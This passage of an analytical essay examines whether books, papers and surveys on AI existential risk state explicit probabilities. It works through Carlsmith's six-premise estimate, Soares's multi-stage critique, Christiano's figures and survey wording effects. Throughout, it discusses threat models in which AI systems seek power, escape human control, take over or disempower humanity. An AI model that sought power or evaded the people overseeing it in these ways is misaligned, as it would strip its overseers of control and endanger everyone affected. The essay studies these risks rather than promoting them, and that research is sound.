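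Bostrom did not object to percentages as such. When the experts gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2075, he replied that the remaining 10% was too low. In 2002 he had put the risk of existential disaster from all causes at no less than 25%. The 2014 book gives no number when it lists human extinction among the outcomes that "may have a significant chance of occurring", yet an endnote to that phrase defends explicit probabilities. Bostrom writes there that forecasters are often overconfident, but that refusing to give numbers wouldn't solve the problem and "would just hide it from view". He says they should widen their ranges instead.

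Bostrom may have Ignored his own advice because he worried about how a number would look. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile, Khatchadourian (2015) wrote that Bostrom "rarely makes concrete predictions" and detected in the book "perhaps a fear of being forthright". Bostrom told the magazine that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject. He also didn't need a number for his conclusion. He holds that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability is enormously valuable, however unlikely it is to begin with, so the book only has to show that the danger is real.

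One person has since recalled Bostrom saying "less than 50% risk of doom" in a lecture about the book, and another believes that his figure at the time was below 20%. Both could be right, since anything below 20% is also below 50%, but neither recollection is supported by a recording or transcript. A video exists of at least one such talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hosted in Berkeley in September 2014 and later publicised (MIRI, 2014), but nothing connects the remark to that talk. Even a confirmed quotation would count as Bostrom's individual statement and wouldn't change how the book is coded.

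### Life 3.0 and Human Compatible

The next two books discuss likelihood even less. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark sets out twelve possible futures. In one, "conquerors", AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them. In another, it keeps some people as a zookeeper keeps animals. Tegmark asks readers which future they would prefer but doesn't rank the futures by probability, so the book scores 0.

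In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, writes that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history and "perhaps the last". Under the rule above, "perhaps" gets a 0. A more generous coder could give it a 1, but this wouldn't change the number of books that contain a percentage. Most of the book is an argument about design. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective and let it optimise. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about, so the better the machine is at optimising, the worse the result of leaving something out. Russell wants machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them. His argument doesn't depend on how likely engineers are to keep using fixed objectives.

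Russell recounts in the book that he told an off-the-record session in Davos in 2015 that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetimes. Within hours, a British newspaper ran a headline about "sociopathic" robots that could overrun the human race within a generation. Russell's "probably" referred to when the technology would arrive, but the headline applied the timeframe to a robot takeover. A headline about Bostrom made much the same change. The preface to *Superintelligence* calls a breakthrough in AI "somewhat likely" this century, while Miles's headline, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, applies that timeframe to humanity's doom.

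### The Precipice

Ord, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, included a table of probabilities for the next hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020). The book puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at 1 in 10, and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. The total from all causes is 1 in 6, of which AI makes up about 60%.

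Ord says the figures are reliable only to the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means roughly 3% to 30%. The figures also take into account that humanity may recognize the dangers and respond, so they are not forecasts of what would happen if everyone carried on as usual.

The AI estimate gets a 3, close to a 4, because Ord shows part of his reasoning. He writes that experts see roughly a 1 in 2 chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within the century, and that nobody should be shocked if such an AI then inherits our future. If all the risk comes from AI of that kind, the second step must have a probability of about 20%, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, but the reader has to derive that figure from the 10% total. The estimate is complete and doesn't depend on anyone building superintelligence first.

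Ord considered using words instead of numbers. He decided against it because people understand the same phrase very differently, as the experiments with climate reports also showed, and because words are little help in comparing risks. He wanted to compare them so that people would put their effort into "the right risks".

Ord also needed numbers to support his thesis that humanity is living through a short and uniquely dangerous period, and that "we cannot survive many centuries with risk like this". At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of getting through four centuries is (5/6)⁴, or about 48%, and the chance of getting through ten is 16%. At 1 in 600 per century, the chance of getting through ten is 98%. Someone could call either risk "serious", but only the higher one fits Ord's claim.

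The size of the estimates is therefore an obvious point to dispute. One critic argued that Ord had greatly overestimated the dangers from both AI and engineered pandemics. The critic conceded that much smaller risks might still deserve far more attention than they get, but said they wouldn't support Ord's claim about this century. The critic also objected to relying on surveys of AI researchers, whose predecessors had wildly inflated hopes in the 1950s and 1960s and again in the 1980s.

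The complaint about surveys is fair, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too high. Forecasters have also expected progress to be slower than it was. A blog post, *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's remark that Go programs might beat the human world champion "in about a decade" if they kept improving at the same rate. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, less than two years after the book came out. If experts are bad at predicting when AI will arrive, that is a reason to consider a wider range of dates, including earlier ones.

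Ord and the critic were at least arguing about the same quantity, while Bostrom's critics had no comparable number to dispute. Brundage quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who saw no plausible way for one project to improve its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world, and Yoshua Bengio, who at the time suspected that AI might run into a wall of complexity. Either point, if correct, should make a reader less worried, but without a number from Bostrom, nobody can tell how much less, or whether he had already allowed for the objection.

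Ord's example did not catch on, even among his friends. William MacAskill, a fellow Oxford philosopher who helped Ord found the effective altruism movement, published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. He reports that experts he knows put the chance of an extinction-level engineered pandemic this century at around 1%, but he doesn't seem to give a figure for an AI takeover. His main concern about AI is that it could lock in one set of values for an extremely long time, whether those values belong to the machines or to whoever controls them. He also treats a takeover differently from other ways humanity could die out, because machines could carry on a civilisation of their own, and the question would then be how good it was. The book still counts as a warning of permanent disempowerment, coded 0 for no explicit probability.

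### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most confident of the books and the hardest to code. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

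The sentence gets a 1 because it contains no figure, although "will" implies a probability well above 50% and could be read as about 100%.

Yudkowsky and Soares have objected to a similar figure. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the danger and then correct his claim, in the same video, that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident. That, they write, "would constitute an insane degree of confidence". A 99.999% estimate leaves one chance in 100,000 of being wrong, compared with one in 100 for a 99% estimate. A coder who turned "will die" into a percentage would have to choose between the two, with no basis in the book for doing so.

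Yudkowsky and Soares also object to giving a single p(doom), which they call "defeatist". They would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. Suppose one person thinks catastrophe is 95% likely if AI development continues and 5% likely if governments stop it, and gives governments a 10% chance of stopping it. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, or 86%. Another person also says 86% but thinks nothing governments do will make any difference. Only the first person has a strong reason to campaign for a halt. If the public hears only "86%" and assumes it means that governments can't change the outcome, people may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster.

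This is a good argument against a single overall number, but it doesn't explain why the book's central claim has no number, because that claim is already conditional on somebody building superintelligence. The authors could have given a probability for that claim and left open whether anyone will be allowed to build superintelligence, which would not have been defeatist.

Their other complaint fits the book better. They write that people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers "a bit like baseball cards" and lose sight of what the numbers mean. In their view, even a 5% chance of killing everyone would far more than justify shutting down the whole field at once. If 5% and 95% call for the same action, the exact figure is a distraction. But this argument works only on readers who agree that a 5% risk justifies a shutdown. Readers who think the benefits of AI might be worth a small risk of extinction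 will want to know how small the risk is, because their decision depends largely on whether it is closer to 5% or 95%.

Despite these objections, the same supplement quotes eleven prominent researchers, nine of whom give a figure. Some give wide ranges. Shane Legg says 5% to 50%, and Jan Leike of Anthropic says 10% to 90%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Russell, one of the two who give no figure, still described the risk without a number in 2025, when he said that even the heads of the AI companies admit to "a significant probability" of causing extinction.

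All eleven also signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to open the book. So nine people who gave a probability elsewhere signed a warning that doesn't include one. The list isn't a fair sample, since having a number to quote probably helped people get onto it, but it shows that signing a document without a probability is poor evidence that someone doesn't have one.

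The book's code remains 1 because the supplement is a separate publication. A coder who treats the supplement as part of the book would record a 3 with a flag for borrowed figures, as with *Superintelligence*.

### The six books compared

| Book | Year | Code | Whose figure | Event | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (Bostrom) | 2014 | 1, or 3 with borrowed figures | Survey respondents: 17.2% on average | Existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrives | None |
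| *Life 3.0* (Tegmark) | 2017 | 0 | None | AI gets rid of humans, as one of twelve futures | None |
| *Human Compatible* (Russell) | 2019 | 0 | None | Humans lose control of AI | None |
| *The Precipice* (Ord) | 2020 | 3 | Ord: about 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years |
| *What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill) | 2022 | 0 | None | AI takes over and locks in its values | None |
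| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares) | 2025 | 1 | None | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | None |

None of the three books from 2014 to 2019 gives its author's own probability. Of the three from 2020 to 2025, only Toby Ord's does, so the rise from 0% to 33% rests on a single book. If figures borrowed from other sources count, *Superintelligence* also qualifies, and each period has one book with a probability. The most recent book gives no figure for its main claim, so there is no sign that later authors have followed Ord's example.

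Whether these authors state a probability doesn't follow from how worried they are. Bostrom thought many of his own points were probably wrong, while Yudkowsky and Soares write as though the matter were almost settled, yet all three give their warnings in words rather than numbers. Ord, who gave a probability, was less alarmed than Yudkowsky and Soares, and his argument fails without one.

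## Research papers and reports, with Carlsmith's estimate worked through

*Superintelligence* gives no probabilities for the steps of its argument, which leaves its implied p(doom) ambiguous, as Joseph Carlsmith pointed out in 2021. His own report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a probability for every step of a similar argument. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, but the estimates are his and not the organization's official view.

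### The six premises

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, if the premises above it are true | Running product |
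|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
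| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Written out, the calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

The 65% for premise 1 is mostly Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. The remaining 20% for premise 2 mainly reflects the possibility that planning and strategic awareness prove less useful than they seem, and that collections of narrow, specialised systems perform most tasks instead.

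Carlsmith found premise 3 hard to think about. Current training methods don't let developers directly control or understand the goals an AI ends up with, which makes the premise more likely. But training hard against power-seeking might remove most of it, ordinary testing should expose many problems, and companies have good reasons not to release an AI that might turn on them.

The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about six Hurricane Katrinas. If the first three premises are true, dangerous systems are available and tempting, and Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to use them and pressure the rest. He also expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, which is one reason he didn't give premise 4 a higher probability. Going from a trillion dollars of damage to the end of human control is another big step, so he gave premise 5 only 40%. He admitted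 he hadn't thought much about premise 6.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The 40% for premise 5 is the chance of permanent disempowerment given that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's numbers and then sees such a disaster should raise their estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 38%, which is 0.40 × 0.95.

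### What happens when a premise changes

Doubling the probability of any premise doubles the total. Someone who raises premise 3 from 40% to 80% but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith gets a total of 10.3%. Raising premise 6 from 95% to 100% only increases the total from 5.1% to 5.4%.

Anyone who is now certain that the technology will arrive by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, which gives a 7.9% probability of catastrophe given that such systems become possible.

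When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises at once, the total ranged from about 1% (he gave 0.1% in 2021) to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had been thinking about.

The May 2022 note that raised the estimate to more than 10% doesn't give new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell what changed. Raising premise 3 alone to 78% would be enough. Smaller increases across the first five premises would also be enough. For example, 75%, 90%, 46%, 75% and 46% give 10.2% if premise 6 stays at 95%. The first change would mean that Carlsmith had become much more pessimistic about alignment (getting AI to have the goals people intend), while the second would mean that he had become slightly more pessimistic about nearly everything. The original estimate gets a 4 because anyone can reconstruct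 it, but the revised figure on its own would get a 3.

### Why Carlsmith gave numbers

Carlsmith thought rough probabilities would communicate his best guesses better than words and make disagreement more productive. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form for the report's reviewers, also says that even rough probabilities are better than words such as "plausible" and "unlikely". The form asked reviewers for probabilities, so their figures don't show that they would have volunteered any.

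The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Their probabilities for the individual premises show where they disagreed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose overall estimate was 0.5%, gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4. But he expected the technology to take longer, thought people would be better at correcting mistakes, and gave only a 50% chance that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, since the AI's values might be only slightly off or even better than ours.

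The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the 0.00002% estimate, thought the technology was 75% likely to arrive, which was higher than Carlsmith's figure. But he put premise 3 at 0.1% and premise 5 at 0.5%. If Aschenbrenner and Thorstad had written only that the risk was small, readers couldn't have known that Aschenbrenner doubted the timing while Thorstad doubted that alignment would be hard.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". The premises are too vague for a prediction market. A catastrophe could also happen without all six being true, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, so he would have added a percentage point or two to the total. Two other cautions suggest the estimate is too high. He suspected that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and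 colleagues who already worried about it.

Carlsmith ends the report by saying that its main point is the "disturbingly substantive" risk, not the specific numbers. On its own, that phrase would get a 1.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought that 5% was much too low and partly blamed the method. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) describes a trap called the multi-stage fallacy. If someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain gives every step of an argument a probability of about 50%, the number of steps largely determines the answer, with three steps giving 12.5% and six giving 1.6%.

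Soares argued that the later probabilities should often be close to 100%, because if the first few premises come true, some common cause probably makes the others likely too. For instance, a civilisation careless enough to let AI do a trillion dollars of damage may well be careless enough to lose control of it altogether.

For the three-premise version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick guesses for the six-premise version multiplied to 69%. He was estimating nearly the same thing both times, but splitting it into more steps lowered the result by eight percentage points. He thought even 77% was probably too low.

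He also showed that the same trick can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares didn't endorse these numbers. Anyone who finds this calculation suspicious should be equally suspicious when the same method produces a low probability of doom.

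Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Splitting that prediction into steps correctly shows how unlikely it is. He thought that AI catastrophe requires at least three things: the technology has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Humanity might, however, survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions for survival.

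Carlsmith's three-premise version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%, almost the same as his six-premise version. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't produce the low estimate, because Carlsmith admitted that he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also told Soares that he was considering whether premises 4 and 5 were more closely connected than his numbers implied.

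Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, objected that the premises encourage people to ask whether some particular AI system will cause a disaster. He argued that safety requires a world in which nobody deploys such a system, which is hard to achieve if many developers can build one. A very high probability of failure might then be justified, but people hesitate to give one because it feels overconfident. Lifland's own six probabilities multiply to 30%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a world was important, but he thought estimating the chance of a good future more broadly would involve too many other problems, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

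One way to check for the bias is to ask people for the probability of each premise and the total separately. The reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In 2023, superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave the six premises 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, and put the overall risk at 1%. Their figures multiply to 0.2%, though part of that gap may come from multiplying medians from different people.

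Both gaps are in the direction Soares predicted, so he was probably right that multiplying tends to lower the answer. But this explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. Soares got 69% from the same six steps that gave Carlsmith 5%, so they must disagree about how likely the steps are. Carlsmith may still have chosen moderate probabilities because they looked moderate, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether he did.

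### Christiano's separate probabilities

Carlsmith estimated the probability of one kind of catastrophe. Paul Christiano gave several probabilities in 2023, after people misinterpreted some numbers he had mentioned on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from AI that other AI builds later |
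| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths for other reasons, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

Christiano puts the probability of a takeover at 22% and the probability of a takeover that kills most humans at 11%, so most people survive in half of his takeover scenarios. The first two rows, 22% for takeover and 20% for mass death, both include that 11%. The probability of a takeover or mass death is therefore 31%, not 42%.

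Christiano could have given 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as his p(doom) without contradicting himself. None of these is strictly a probability of human extinction, because by "most humans" he meant more than half.

Like Ord's estimates, the figures assume that people try to prevent a disaster. If nobody tried, Christiano would have raised the 15% to about 50%.

He told readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. Only the 15% was closely related to his job, and he didn't recommend relying on even that. The last row still gets a 4 because 22 + 9 + 15 = 46 and a reader can see where each part comes from. However, it belongs with individual statements rather than research papers because it is one person's post.

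### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with four ways humanity might survive, all of which would have to fail for AI to destroy it. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

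To get a p(doom), they multiply the probabilities of the four failures, each assuming that the earlier protections have failed. If each protection has a 50% chance of working, p(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each one a 90% chance gets 0.01%, while a pessimist who gives each one 10% gets 66%. Someone who has the most faith in a ban, and gives the four protections a 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of working, gets 48%.

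The optimist's and pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine for each protection, and so by a factor of 6,561 for destruction. The paper mistakenly applies that factor to the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three. It also makes a mistake in the range for a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each protection between 5% and 25%. The chance of destruction should run from about 32% to 81%, but the paper puts the low end at 24%. Neither mistake affects the conclusion, and readers can find them only because the paper shows its working.

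Cappelen and colleagues assign most of these percentages to hypothetical people, but they themselves claim that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". If there is at most an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI, there is at least a 20% chance that it arrives. Keeping the total risk below 5% then requires more than 75% confidence that the AI's goals or human oversight will save us. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties facing both make such confidence hard to justify.

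The 5% floor is sensitive to how many protections are counted. If each of the four has a 50% chance of working, adding a fifth with the same chance reduces the probability of destruction from 6.25% to 3.1%. "AI Survival Stories" acknowledges that there may be other ways to survive but sees no obvious reason to think that these would justify the optimist's 0.01%. That may be true, since 3.1% is still far above 0.01%, but it is already below the paper's floor. Soares's complaint about counting steps applies here too, even though the paper describes its approach as a change from stories of destruction to stories of survival.

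Their estimate is about 5%, like Carlsmith's, but that doesn't mean they agree with him, because his estimate runs to 2070 and theirs covers a few thousand years. Their definition of destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and AI so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, which Christiano would presumably count as a takeover.

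*AI Survival Stories* gets a 4 because readers can multiply 20% by 25% to get 5%. A strict coder could give it a 3 on the grounds that the 20% is only an example. Under either score, the paper states an explicit probability.

### Papers that warn without a number

Most of the other prominent papers don't attempt a calculation. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and 22 others warned that unchecked progress in AI could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The warning gets a 0 because it gives no indication of likelihood beyond the word "could".

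The paper does use numbers for other things, such as its call for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Readers could better judge whether a third is too much or too little if they knew how big the authors think the danger is.

Bengio had given a figure of about 20% the year before, and Hinton has given figures too. Perhaps 25 authors couldn't agree on a number, or perhaps nobody suggested one. Having many authors can't be the whole explanation, because *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has only three, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, and doesn't give its own probability either. Hendrycks has since put the risk at over 80%.

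The *Overview* sorts the dangers by cause. People could use AI maliciously, competition could push companies and countries to deploy it too soon, careless organisations could have accidents, or AI systems could escape human control. The paper describes how each could lead to disaster and suggests ways to prevent it. That doesn't require probabilities, but someone deciding which of the four to work on would want to know which is most likely.

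Other overviews have the same gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* divides dangers into misuse, misalignment and the wider effects of AI on society, then ranks harms by severity, from those that affect individuals to those from which humanity could never recover. A graph near the beginning shows risk rising with AI capabilities, but according to its caption, the curves are illustrative and don't represent any particular forecast. The paper leaves the quantification of existential risk to an appendix.

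*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophe in which no AI system seizes power. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that need disappears and people lose much of their influence. The changes reinforce each other. For example, wealth that no longer depends on human workers can shape politics and culture in ways that speed up the replacement of workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that this could end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The warning again gets a 0.

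Carlsmith's method would fit this argument badly. It works best when events must happen in sequence, but here the economy, culture and the state all drive changes in one another. People can still give an overall estimate, as Christiano did when he put 15% on all the ways of ruining the future that involve neither a takeover nor mass death, without working out the details of any of them.

### RAND asks whether extinction is possible

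RAND, an American research organisation best known for its national security work, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI could kill everyone in any scenario. They examined three, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate damage to the climate).

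Extinction is a very demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's population would still leave about 800,000 people alive. RAND's researchers concluded that it would be extremely hard for AI to cause extinction, but they couldn't rule it out.

Unlike Carlsmith's estimate, RAND's finding that the risk can't be ruled out doesn't indicate how likely it is, because such a risk could be tiny or enormous. The finding is therefore coded 0, and a strict coder might not count it as a warning.

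A coder relying on news coverage could easily record something else. The Sociable summarised the finding as AI being "currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own", which would get a 1. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". He is comparing only how tangible the dangers seem, but a coder could mistake this for a comparison of likelihoods, which would get a 2. The same article misdates the one-sentence statement on extinction risk as 2024 instead of 2023.

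### The papers compared

| Work | Year | Code | Figure | Event | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | 2021 | 4 | About 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | 2023 | 0 | None | Catastrophe, up to extinction | None |
| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* | 2024 | 0 | None | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity | None |
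| *AI Survival Stories* | 2025 | 4, or 3 on a strict reading | At least 5% | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | 2025 | 0 | None | Permanent disempowerment | None |
| *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* | 2025 | 0 | None | Extinction | None |
| Christiano's figures (individual statement) | 2023 | 4 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI |

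Excluding Christiano, two of the six papers and reports give an explicit probability, but a third is not a reliable estimate for research papers in general. Carlsmith's report would belong in any count, but *AI Survival Stories* is much less well known, and including it because it calculates a p(doom) would repeat the mistake behind Wikipedia's table. Without that paper, the share falls to one in five.

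The papers also show no trend over time toward or away from stating probabilities. The most detailed estimate is the oldest, and the papers from 2025 include one calculation and two warnings without one. Whether a paper gives a number depends more on its purpose than on its date. Carlsmith set out to estimate the risk, as did Cappelen and colleagues, so they needed a number. The others wanted to catalogue dangers, propose policies, describe a neglected route to disaster or test whether extinction was possible, none of which required saying how likely it was.

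## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys have probably produced more probabilities of AI catastrophe than all books and papers combined, but the tally excludes them. Respondents give a number because the questionnaire has a box for one, so their answers don't show whether they would include a number in their own warnings. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, doubted that the answers reflect real beliefs, writing that researchers will "provide a number on a survey" but that it isn't "their" probability.

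Survey writers choose which risks respondents discuss unless they ask open questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 and included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, which a different coder might have grouped with existential risk.

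O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their 3% is compatible with the higher figures from other surveys, because someone can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry most about fraud. It suggests, however, that few researchers would bring up extinction first unprompted.

Asking people whether they agree with a statement doesn't require them to give a number, but the answers can be hard to interpret. In the survey of 111 experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, but someone who does could put the probability at 0.1% or 10%.

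Surveys still matter to the count because authors borrow figures from them, as Bostrom did in *Superintelligence*.

### Who answered, and what they were estimating

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | People at a conference on global catastrophic risk | Extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100 | Median 5% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, published 2016 | 170 people from AI conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of the most-cited AI authors | Existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrives | Mean 17.2% |
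| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, if AI surpasses people at every task | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 machine learning researchers | Same as 2016 | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Same as 2016 | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI specialists |
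| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people at an invitation-only summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

About two thirds of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most researchers. The most-cited authors, who were less worried on average, accounted for only 29 of the 170 respondents.

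AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, tried to reach ordinary researchers by writing to people who had recently published at major AI conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) got replies from 738 of about 4,271 people, or 17%. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), expanded the pool from two publication venues to six and got replies from 15%.

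All three AI Impacts surveys included the same question, in which respondents had to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The probability given to the "extremely bad" outcome is therefore conditional on that assumption and has no time horizon. It can also include disasters that leave people alive, because extinction is only an example. A different team asked researchers a similar question in 2019 and got a median of 2% for that outcome.

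AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its leader, Katja Grace, wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. In March 2026, traders were still waiting for them on the Manifold prediction market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament first made forecasts alone, then joined teams and spent months trying to persuade one another. Their forecasts didn't converge, and the AI specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%. In a later project, the institute paired people who were worried about AI with sceptics. The typical pair's estimates for 2100 were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to one of the best questions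 they found that would be settled by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points.

The highest figures in the table come from the February 2026 summit. Its organisers invited people because they work on existential risk, so their high estimates are unsurprising. The question also didn't mention AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

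Self-selected audiences can give even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted one of the 2023 questions for people attending an event at Harvard. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The audience may not account for the whole difference, because the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question and AI improved a lot in the two years between the surveys.

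### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What would cause it | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

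The second row is higher than the first, but it should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to extinction. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. When the same gap appeared in 2022, AI Impacts suggested that it might be noise, or that a disaster is easier to believe in when it comes with a specific story. The gap was still there in the 2023 survey, which had several times as many answers, so noise is now the less likely explanation.

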